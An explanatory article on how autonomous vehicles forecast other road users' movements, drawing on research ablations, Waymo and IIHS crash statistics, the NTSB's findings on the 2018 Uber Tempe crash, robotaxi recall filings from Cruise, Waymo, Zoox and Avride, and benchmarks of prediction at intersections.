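*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) replaced a planner's learned forecasts with the assumption that each road user keeps a constant speed and turn rate. This increased both planning errors and collisions in open-loop tests. Removing the learned cost function had a similar effect. The constant-motion assumption is still a forecast, so the experiment shows the value of better forecasts rather than of forecasting itself.

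*MAPLE* (2026) instead adds forecasting to an end-to-end system. Training the network to estimate the next state of the scene raised its Bench2Drive driving score by 2.3 points. Scores can differ by about five points between runs of the same system, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

*ProDrive* (2026) tests whether its network needs to model the future explicitly or could just learn to score the car's candidate paths. Without explicit modelling, the progress score fell to 79.5 out of 100. A version that still modelled the future but no longer received detailed information about the car's plan scored slightly higher, at 80.3, but still below the full system.

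A network may also benefit from learning to forecast even if it doesn't produce forecasts on the road. *SV-WAM* (2026) trains one network to generate both future video and the ego vehicle's path. When a mask limited which parts of the network could exchange information, turning off video generation during driving did not change planning performance, so any benefit from the video in that version must have come during training. With video generation off, however, the network no longer produces a forecast that a safety layer could use.

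*MAP* (2025) gives a more mixed result. Removing some modules from an existing end-to-end system made surprisingly little difference, possibly because the planner was not using their outputs well. The paper's own simpler system, which leaves out tracking, motion forecasting and forecasts of occupied space, had a higher collision rate. The researchers suspect the omissions caused this, but they removed all three together, so the result does not isolate the effect of forecasting.

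### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, so they contain general knowledge that driving recordings may lack. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to use them: converting tracks into a form that a language model can process, combining sensor data with text, and having the model apply traffic rules and physical limits as it reasons about a path. The model can then use common sense and social conventions to make forecasts, and explain those forecasts in words.

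Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space could drive past. A vision-language model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo also uses such a model to interpret a police officer's hand signals at the scene of a collision. A predictor that receives only the officer's position and speed could not predict which line of traffic is about to move.

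*AutoMoT* (2026) tests whether this general knowledge improves planning by replacing its pretrained vision-language model, which has about four billion parameters, with the same network started from random values. The car's planned paths became less accurate, especially further into the future. This suggests that the pretraining helped, but path accuracy is a poor guide to safe driving.

Delay is a major drawback of large models. If a model takes one second to respond, a car at 40 mph travels 18 m before it does. Dai and colleagues list delay, scarce data and reliability on real roads as the main challenges, and suggest training smaller models to imitate the large ones. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive on their own. It uses one for slower reasoning alongside a faster network that combines data from all the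 sensors.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements or details. A written explanation may help engineers find such an error, but it can also be false.

### What developers say they use in 2026

Waymo's design is closer to end-to-end driving than its separate safety layer might suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera data directly into planned paths, detected objects and road features.

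Waymo trains large models for its robotaxis, then uses them to train smaller ones that can run in the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of conference slides by the head of its machine-learning platform, lists "agent predictions" as an output of the main model, alongside driving actions. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He gave no figures for the comparison, and Axios notes that strict standards also favour Waymo because of its long head start.

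Zoox's safety case, which CleanTechnica reprinted, describes a more traditional division into five connected functions: localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) also names perception, prediction and planning systems. Motional was then running a supervised passenger service in Las Vegas. Neither description shows whether the company trains these functions separately or together.

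Wayve, a British developer, favours end-to-end driving but does not expect more data alone to make it safe. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the architecture also has to be designed for safety.

Tesla has gone furthest in rejecting separate stages. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that its robotaxis were operating without a human supervisor in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and that 1.3 million customer vehicles had its self-driving software. His talk describes no separate predictor in the car. For testing, however, Tesla has a second network that forecasts what the cameras will record after each action the car takes.

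Each Tesla also has two main chips that run copies of the driving network and check each other. This protects the car if one chip fails. But if the network misjudges a pedestrian, both copies are likely to make the same mistake. Zoox's collision checker has its own perception, so it may still detect the pedestrian.

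## What do crash records and stress tests show about failed forecasts?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and crashed far less often than people driving in the same areas. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table covers the main types of injury crash, regardless of who was at fault.

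| Type of injury crash | Estimate for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, sideways contact | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Overall, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

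These rates measure the whole system, including the sensors, the planner and the brakes. Single-vehicle crashes fell as sharply as those at intersections, although avoiding a lamp post requires no forecast of other road users. The human figures also include drivers who were drunk or looking at a phone, problems that Waymo's cars don't have. When a forecast is wrong, the car may still avoid a crash by braking late and hard, so a low crash rate doesn't show that the forecasts were good.

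### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, also found a large difference. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Self-driving companies have had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report real damage. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

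In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The study's judgements are independent, but its mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo.

The difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers depends heavily on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 0.31 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a difference of 76%. Waymo's own figures for the city are 0.67 for its cars and 6.71 for human drivers, a difference of 90%. Waymo's estimate for human drivers is about five times as high, partly because it gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and partly because it includes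 injury crashes that people did not report to the police. The two studies also cover different years.

Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes, and possibly to another five. Most of the rest began with somebody else's mistake. Better forecasting might still have prevented some of them, for example by predicting that a driver was about to run a red light, but it could have done little about others, since the Waymo car was stopped in 28 of the 64.

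Nobody can make the same comparison for the other companies because they report their crashes but not how many miles they drive without a human driver (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Individual crashes are more useful for finding out how forecasts fail.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software predicted as the SUV approached her.

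| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the SUV's left |
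| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the SUV's path |

The forecast depended on how the software labelled the object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, it normally assumed the goal was to continue along that lane and combined this with the object's track to generate possible paths. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier track, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object of unknown speed.

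Keeping her track history might not have been enough to predict her path correctly. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had labelled her a "vehicle" for long enough to build a short track, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car normally would. A constant-velocity forecast that ignored the labels would probably have done better, because her positions over the previous second or two showed her crossing the road towards the SUV's lane.

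The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, which the system's design did not account for.

The SUV was about 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. With a correct forecast and a delay of half a second, it could have stopped in 67 m by braking at 3.5 m/s², half the maximum that Uber allowed its software to use. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 22 m away and needed 27 m to stop even at that maximum.

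Uber had also programmed the software to suppress braking for one second if avoiding a collision required very hard or very abrupt braking. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. The SUV covered nearly 19 m during that second. Afterwards, if the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

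### The forecast, the operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down. The board also blamed Uber's self-driving division for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to guard against their growing inattention. It listed the pedestrian's drug use and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors.

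The software didn't slow the SUV earlier because its forecast failed. Uber had separately decided to suppress the brakes and to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

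After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's track when its label changes. It also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m, predicted that she would cross and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that Uber had fixed the known case, but the new software could still fail on other objects.

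### Forecasts from broken tracks

*HiMAP*, from February 2026, tests a similar failure on Argoverse 2 by removing the identities that link each detection to the next, so the predictor receives only a set of detections for each past moment. If two cars were in neighbouring lanes a second ago, the predictor has to infer which one it is now forecasting.

The system first records how the lanes were occupied at each past moment. It then reconstructs the road user's path backwards from their current state, one step at a time, using attention to find the earlier detections that fit. The decoder uses this reconstructed history in place of a track.

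Without identities, *HiMAP* had an average error 12% lower, a final error 11% lower and a miss rate 4% lower than QCNet, which had been trained further for the same task. It came close to some predictors that received perfect tracks. Trackers break identities often enough to matter. Most published scores on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker keeps the right identity, are below 72%.

The test is easier than the situation in Tempe, however, because every detection in it still comes with the road user's speed, heading and class. Uber's software lost the woman's speed whenever it reclassified her, and it also got her class wrong.

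Another approach, used in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, 2026), is to give the predictor an estimate of the tracker's uncertainty about each observation. Earlier methods mostly try to clean the track first, which can hide that it was unreliable. With an uncertainty estimate, software that had just relabelled an object could report its position and mark its speed as unknown, instead of treating the object as stationary.

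Abdel Madjid and colleagues found that most existing prediction methods assume error-free tracks, and they list robustness to detection and tracking errors as a research gap. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that predictors trained on carefully corrected data often struggle on the road, and that including such errors in training helps.

Tests with real detections can understate a predictor's error, because the software can measure error only for forecasts it has matched to a recorded road user. If a detector misses the five pedestrians in a scene who are hardest to see, the predictor makes no forecasts for them. Its average error then covers only the easier cases and may be lower than that of a system that detected everyone.

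### A bus and a towed pickup

An autonomous car can detect a vehicle reliably and still forecast its path wrongly if the vehicle moves in an unusual way. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a flexible connection.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a Cruise car first detected both sections of an articulated bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear section would follow it, so the car started braking too late to avoid hitting the bus.

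The rear section was directly ahead and in full view, but the forecast relied on the front section, which the car could no longer detect. For example, if the bus had been travelling at 6 m/s and began to brake at 2 m/s², a forecast that kept the front section at its old speed would have put the whole bus 4 m too far ahead after two seconds. A predictor whose uncertainty about the front section grew while it was hidden, as a Kalman filter's does, would have given more weight to the visible section as time passed.

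Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks earlier, and all 300 cars in the recall had it. The company updated them two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within several minutes. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle so that it stuck out into the lane to the right. Each Waymo car was moving in the same direction as the pickup at a similar speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) attributes the risk to incorrect predictions of how a vehicle towed in this way would move.

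The report doesn't describe the predicted path, but the software may have expected the pickup to move in line with its wheels, as cars normally do. If the pickup was moving at 10 m/s and its body was 20° out of line with its direction of travel, a forecast along its body would be off sideways by 3.4 m, about the width of a lane, after one second. Depending on which way the pickup was angled, the software could have predicted that it was about to leave the Waymo car's lane.

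The second collision shows a risk specific to fleets. The two Waymo cars probably made the same mistake about the pickup because they ran the same software, whereas two human drivers might have guessed differently. Shared software also made the fault easier to fix, and Waymo had updated all 444 recalled vehicles by 12 January 2024.

### Unfamiliar cities and roads

Road layouts, traffic rules and driving habits can all differ in a new city. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a network to imitate human drivers in Boston, then tested it in simulated nine-second scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The network reached its destination in only 42% of the scenes.

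The researchers then trained it further on a map of Singapore, with copies of the network driving every vehicle. It gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. To keep its driving humanlike, they penalised it for moving too far from what it had learned in Boston. Its success rate rose to more than 90%, and its score for realistic driving rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

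It did this without any recordings of drivers in Singapore. The practice used only the map and general information such as speed limits and traffic density. The unfamiliar road layout and rules therefore probably caused much of the original failure. Altered roads in a familiar city could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale, such as when roadworks send traffic down the wrong side of a street.

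The test evaluates a network that drives, so it gives little direct evidence about predictors. Success also means only getting close enough to the destination in time, so a car that failed may have been slow or lost rather than crashed. For predictors, Wang and colleagues cite *UniTraj* by Feng and colleagues, in which even leading predictors with large training sets struggled in new cities.

Waymo's crash rates suggest that a company can repeat good results in new places if it prepares for them. Its rate of injury crashes in and around Atlanta, where it has driven only 8.6 million miles, was 87% below Waymo's estimate for human drivers. But Waymo chooses where and when to expand, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their own results may not apply to its future locations.

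### Braking for dangers that are not there

In 2018, Uber's software suppressed emergency braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. After the Tempe crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and told the NTSB that hard braking for false alarms did not increase. But other companies have had trouble with needless braking, and two of them recalled their software because of it.

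NHTSA began investigating Cruise in December 2022, after three reports of vehicles running into the back of Cruise cars that had braked hard. All three cars had a safety driver on board. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 cars and says their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. It gives three possible reasons:

- The software wrongly predicted the path of the road user behind.
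- That road user was so close that the sensors measured its position less precisely.
- The software reacted to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

Only the first is clearly a failed forecast. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related, but did not divide them among the three causes. Its software updates changed detection, prediction and planning together, so they don't help separate the causes either.

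Cruise gave NHTSA data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly very rarely, and much less often than human drivers. NHTSA still asked for a recall. Cruise filed one to close the investigation, but said it did not agree that a recall was necessary.

Cruise's comparison is relevant, because a car that never braked needlessly would probably brake too late for some real dangers. But a risk that is low on average can still be high in particular situations. If a car brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles, the danger is much greater with a motorcycle 5 m behind than with an empty road behind. The conditions in Cruise's recall all involve somebody close behind, who has the least time to react.

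Zoox recalled its software in March 2025 after motorcycles hit two of its cars from behind within four days in April 2024. Both cars had a safety driver on board. According to Zoox, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the other car and moved across its lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

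The San Francisco collision involved a wrong forecast. In Las Vegas, the software may have wrongly predicted that the cyclist would move into the car's path, or the planner may have overreacted to a correct forecast. Zoox argued for months that neither problem was a defect, because the collisions were minor and the situations were rare. It had also updated its software and found no further cases. It filed the recall in light of NHTSA's position.

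Needless braking may help explain why front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in Waymo's figures. They make up almost half of its injury crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91% below that of human drivers, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, so the true rate could be slightly higher than for human drivers. Many of the Waymo cars may have been waiting at a light, so these numbers don't show how often sudden braking caused the crash.

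### Removing road users who should not matter

A car that brakes for a cyclist who is no threat is responding to somebody it could have ignored. *CausalAgents* (2022) tests predictors for a related weakness by deleting road users from recorded scenes. If a parked car around the corner has no influence on what happens, deleting it should leave the forecast unchanged. In symbols, a predictor f passes if

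f(X + ΔX) = f(X)

where X is the recorded scene and ΔX is the deletion. One version of the test removes every road user who has no influence. Another removes only as many of them as there are road users who do matter. If three people matter in a scene with 20 others, it removes three of the 20 at random. A final version removes those who matter, as a check that the predictor responds to them at all. A predictor that ignored everybody would pass the first two versions perfectly.

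Deciding which road users matter is difficult because even stationary ones can have an influence. For example, a car stopped in a lane forces others to go around it. The test also only deletes road users. It does not shift them slightly or add noise to their positions, although real sensors make those errors more often.

The same deletions can serve as training data. Training a predictor to produce the same path when irrelevant road users are removed from a scene discourages it from relying on them. Otherwise, it may learn accidental links, such as expecting slow traffic wherever there are many parked cars, and make worse forecasts on streets where those links do not hold.

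### What recall filings leave out

Avride, a company that tests self-driving cars with an operator on board, recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August 2026. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026), the cars could veer or merge into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving it enough room. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents that Avride reported between December 2025 and April 2026.

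The report gives the cause as "scenario-dependent constraints" that could lead the software to make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". That description fits several faults. The detector may have missed the other vehicle, the predictor may have overestimated the chance that it would slow down, or the planner may have accepted too small a gap.

Avride's remedy does not show whether the predictor or the planner was at fault. The company limited sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict. These appear to be changes to the planner, and stricter limits there can also compensate for poor forecasts. If the predictor was at fault, it could still miss some conflicts, and the block on lane changes would not apply to them. In July 2026, Avride began adding a collision warning for the operators in case the behaviour happened again.

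Cruise's report on the bus and Waymo's report on the pickup are clearer because both companies name prediction as the problem. But both entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause, and neither gave the probabilities its software assigned to possible paths. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the software left out the path the other vehicle took or included it with too low a probability. Fixing an omission would require better coverage of possible paths, while fixing a low probability would require better calibration.

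The Tempe investigation could go further because Uber gave the NTSB the software's forecasts for each moment before the crash. Waymo's public reply about the Santa Monica collision contains no such forecasts. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions companies send to NHTSA contained redactions, and that companies had redacted some completely.

Recalls and crash reports also miss most failed forecasts. A car may predict that a pedestrian will wait, then stop in time when she steps out. The company may record the error, but it isn't required to publish errors that end without a collision.

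## Why do forecasts fail at complex intersections?

Road users have more options at an intersection than on the open road, and their recent movement often gives little sign of which one they will take. About a quarter of traffic deaths and half of traffic injuries in the United States happen at intersections, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*. Intersections, pedestrians and debris on the road are the three largest groups in *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's dataset of rare and difficult scenes.

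### Counting the paths

A driver approaching a four-way junction can usually turn right, go straight on or turn left, so there are 12 paths through it, or 16 with U-turns. If one car arrives on each approach, the four drivers' choices can combine in 3⁴ = 81 ways, not counting the order in which they go.

Traffic engineers count conflict points, which North Carolina's transport department defines as places where two streams of traffic cross, merge or split (NCDOT's *C62 Guidance*). FHWA counts nine at a three-way junction and 32 at a four-way junction. A four-way junction has 12 paths, three from each approach. Each approach has two points where paths split, and each exit has two where paths merge, which makes eight of each. The other 16 are crossing points: four between two cars going straight, eight between a car turning left and one going straight, and four between two cars turning left.

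Traffic lights keep most of these conflicts from arising at the same time. When northbound and southbound traffic both have a green light, only eight of the 32 remain. Two of the eight are crossing conflicts, and both occur when a vehicle makes an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic that is going straight.

The car can also misjudge the traffic lights. Suppose its light turns red while it is waiting in the junction to turn left. If it assumes that the oncoming drivers also have a red light, it will predict that they will stop, but at some junctions their light stays green for longer. At junctions without signals, drivers often settle among themselves who goes first, so the predictor needs to forecast their movements jointly. Some drivers also ignore the lane markings, as happened in a crash involving a Cruise robotaxi.

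### The Cruise left turn

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn. According to Cruise's August 2022 recall report, an oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane for buses and right turns. The Cruise car predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into its path, and braked hard partway through its own turn to avoid a front-end collision. The other vehicle instead left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side, injuring two people (Shepardson, 2022, *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, Reuters).

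The car had braked to avoid a merging conflict, but it stopped where the other vehicle's path crossed its own. That vehicle's speed may have been a clue that it would not turn right. Rounding a corner with a radius of 12 m at 40 mph takes a sideways acceleration of almost 27 m/s², nearly three times gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide. Slowing to 13 mph over the last 20 m before the corner would have required braking at 7 m/s². If the vehicle was closer than 20 m and still travelling at 40 mph, a right turn was very unlikely. Cruise's report does not give the distance, so the forecast may have been reasonable when the car made it.

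Speed also affects whether it is safe to start the turn. An oncoming vehicle 50 m away arrives in 4.5 s at 25 mph but 2.8 s at 40 mph. If the ego vehicle needs 4 s to clear the oncoming lanes, it has time only in the first case. Once the ego vehicle is partway across, it may have no response that is safe whether the oncoming vehicle goes straight or turns right. Stopping leaves it in the path of a vehicle going straight, while continuing may put it in the path of one turning right. Waiting before the turn would be safe in either case.

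Cruise said the car faced two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. The police found the other driver most at fault, for driving too fast in a right-turn-only lane. NHTSA put more weight on the software, which it said could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or be "insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path (Lincoln Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash*). Both can be right, since a driver can be at fault in a crash that a better forecast would have prevented. Cruise itself reported that the software it released on 6 July would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, so the car was not limited to the two risks.

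Cruise also said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. But with only one crash to go on, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 22,000 turns. Cruise suspended these turns across its fleet and reduced its service area, then gradually resumed the turns after the update. It filed a recall for 80 vehicles at NHTSA's suggestion. The version of the filing that NHTSA published does not give a cause.

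### The Zoox driveway collision

Driveways also create conflict points, and the Texas transport department advises engineers to consider this when deciding where to put driveways (TxDOT's *13.2.1 Intersection Characteristics*). On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, but nobody was hurt. According to Zoox's May 2025 recall report, the problem arises when a vehicle creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software could make an "inaccurately confident" prediction that the vehicle would continue into the lane, plan the robotaxi's path around that prediction, and be unable to respond in time. Zoox said this happened only at speeds above 40 mph.

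A planner would normally brake for a car that is predicted to pull out. Zoox's report does not describe the planned path, but the robotaxi's software may have predicted that the other car would be out of the way before the robotaxi arrived. Suppose the front of a 4.8 m car is at the edge of the robotaxi's lane, moving across it at 3 m/s, and the robotaxi is 50 m away at 40 mph. If the car keeps that speed, it will have moved 8.4 m when the robotaxi arrives 2.8 s later, just enough to clear a 3.5 m lane. If it stops after 1 m, its front end will still be in the lane.

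Cruise's software gave more weight to the lane rule than to the other vehicle's speed, while Zoox's software predicted that the other car would keep moving. Cruise's software might have done better with a constant-velocity forecast, which would have predicted that the speeding vehicle would go straight through the junction. Zoox's might have done better with a forecast based on right of way, which would have predicted that the car at the driveway would stop for the robotaxi. Always giving more weight to rules, or always to motion, would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. The predictor needs to keep both possible outcomes and give each a well-calibrated probability.

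### Accuracy by manoeuvre

Turns are hard to forecast partly because the predictor often has to do so before they begin. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, tested a small neural network on 24,984 scenes from Argoverse 2. It predicted a single six-second path from a road user's track, without a map or information about neighbours. About 74% of the road users went straight on, and 13% changed heading by more than 45°. With one observation a second, the network's average error was 3.75 m overall but about 6.7 m on turns. Forecasts that assumed constant velocity had average errors of 5.09 m overall and 8.50 m on turns.

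Gadzhiev and Morochko compared these results with those from ten observations a second. With the sparser data, the network's error was 21.5% higher on turns and 20.3% higher on straight paths, so the sparser data worsened forecasts only slightly more on turns. They suggest that the track before a turn is often nearly straight, in which case observing it more often would not reveal the turn.

In one failure case from *SHARP*, a car waiting at an intersection later turns right, though its past motion gave no sign of a turn. In another, a car turns into a driveway that is missing from the map. *DeMo++* (2025) includes a complex intersection where the predictor misses a vehicle's route to one of several exit roads.

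Starting and stopping also matter at junctions, and average errors can be misleading for both. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) sorts Waymo's recordings by type of movement. The table gives average errors in metres for vehicles. MotionCNN uses a map and predicts six paths, but only the one closest to the actual path is scored. The other two models predict one path each.

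| Vehicle's movement | Constant velocity | Basic LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.87 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Not straight | 2.75 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| Starting | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Stopping | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Standing still | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The constant-velocity model has the lowest error for vehicles that start moving, even though it always predicts that a stationary vehicle will stay where it is. Its error is low because many of these vehicles stay still for most of the eight seconds. MotionCNN predicts starts badly, partly because it was trained on Waymo's selected road users, fewer than one in 1,000 of whom started from rest.

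### Results at individual junctions

Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026), in *PRISA*, trained predictors on roadside lidar data from three junctions and tested each predictor on later recordings from the same place. The most accurate, FlowChain, had average errors of 0.65 m and 0.49 m at two junctions in a public dataset, and 0.51 m at a signalled junction in Chattanooga, Tennessee. These forecasts covered only 2.4 seconds. Forecasts that assumed constant velocity had errors of 1.8 m to 2.4 m and were worst on turns.

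Even FlowChain tended to predict at first that vehicles slowing down or turning would continue straight. This "straight-motion bias" caused false alarms in Chattanooga. In ten minutes, the system flagged 783 pairs of vehicles predicted to occupy the same space within 1.5 seconds of each other. Bang and colleagues attribute only part of this total to the bias, but a planner that braked for every such warning would hold up traffic. The system flagged only six conflicts between a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist, because the lights there give pedestrians a separate phase.

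Emergency vehicles upset the normal right of way. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests predictors on seven kinds of encounter with them. The best neural network had an average error of 1.88 m, compared with 1.44 m for a model that assumes constant velocity. For seven of the nine methods, the hardest case was an emergency vehicle going through a junction with stop signs, where other drivers have to respond to it while also negotiating with each other. The networks were trained on other datasets, some of them recorded on freeways, so unfamiliar data probably explains part of their poor performance.

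### New junctions and roundabouts

Training in one place can help a model forecast in another, but local data still matters. *Beyond Features* (2025) trained QCNet on a dataset called L4 and tested it on Argoverse 2, where the closest predicted path had a final error of 0.99 m. Adding Argoverse 2 to the training data cut this to 0.82 m and barely changed the error on L4, which rose from 0.69 m to 0.70 m.

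*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (2026) reports better transfer for a model of simulated drivers that was trained at one intersection and tested at a second. At the second intersection, it reproduced five features of driver interaction more closely than an earlier model trained there. One pass through data from the second intersection brought its results close to those of full training. However, the test measures how realistic the simulated drivers are as a group, and a model can reproduce group behavior while mispredicting what an individual driver will do.

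*ROSA* (2026) finds from earlier work that predictors covering both vehicles and pedestrians tend to do worse at roundabouts than at intersections, even though a roundabout has only eight conflict points, according to NCDOT. None of these has to be a crossing point, because traffic merges at the four entries and splits at the four exits. But drivers have to judge gaps continuously, without a signal showing who goes first. In simulated roundabouts, *CARLA-Round* (Zhou, Yuan and Han, 2026) found that traffic density had the largest effect on how hard vehicles were to forecast.

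Training data may also contain too few roundabouts; *Beyond Features* notes that Argoverse 2 has only a few. In one of the paper's examples, a car stopped before entering a roundabout. A predictor with stop-line information was more likely than one without it to predict that the car would enter, so a more detailed map does not always help.

### Signals, maps and manoeuvre goals

Two predictors for signalled junctions show how much each kind of information contributes. I2XTraj, from *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025), runs on a roadside computer. The predictor in *V2X-RECT* (2025) combines a car's own tracks with those from roadside sensors or other vehicles. Both receive each light's colour and the time left before it changes. The table gives the final error, in metres, of the closest of six forecasts.

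| Information added | Predictor | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | I2XTraj, one road user | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Signals | I2XTraj, joint forecast | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Signals | V2X-RECT | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Map | I2XTraj, one road user | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Map | I2XTraj, joint forecast | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Manoeuvre goals | I2XTraj, one road user | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Manoeuvre goals | I2XTraj, joint forecast | 1.16 | 1.12 |

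Adding traffic-signal data reduced I2XTraj's final error by 2.6% to 7.4%. The average gain is probably small because many road users aren't about to respond to a change of light, and because the movement of other cars often reveals the light's colour. In some scenes, though, the signal changes the whole forecast. In one, a green light was about to end, and I2XTraj correctly predicted that a slow car would speed up to get through. In another, a car was creeping forward in a lane for left turns and U-turns while the left-turn light was red, and I2XTraj correctly predicted a U-turn.

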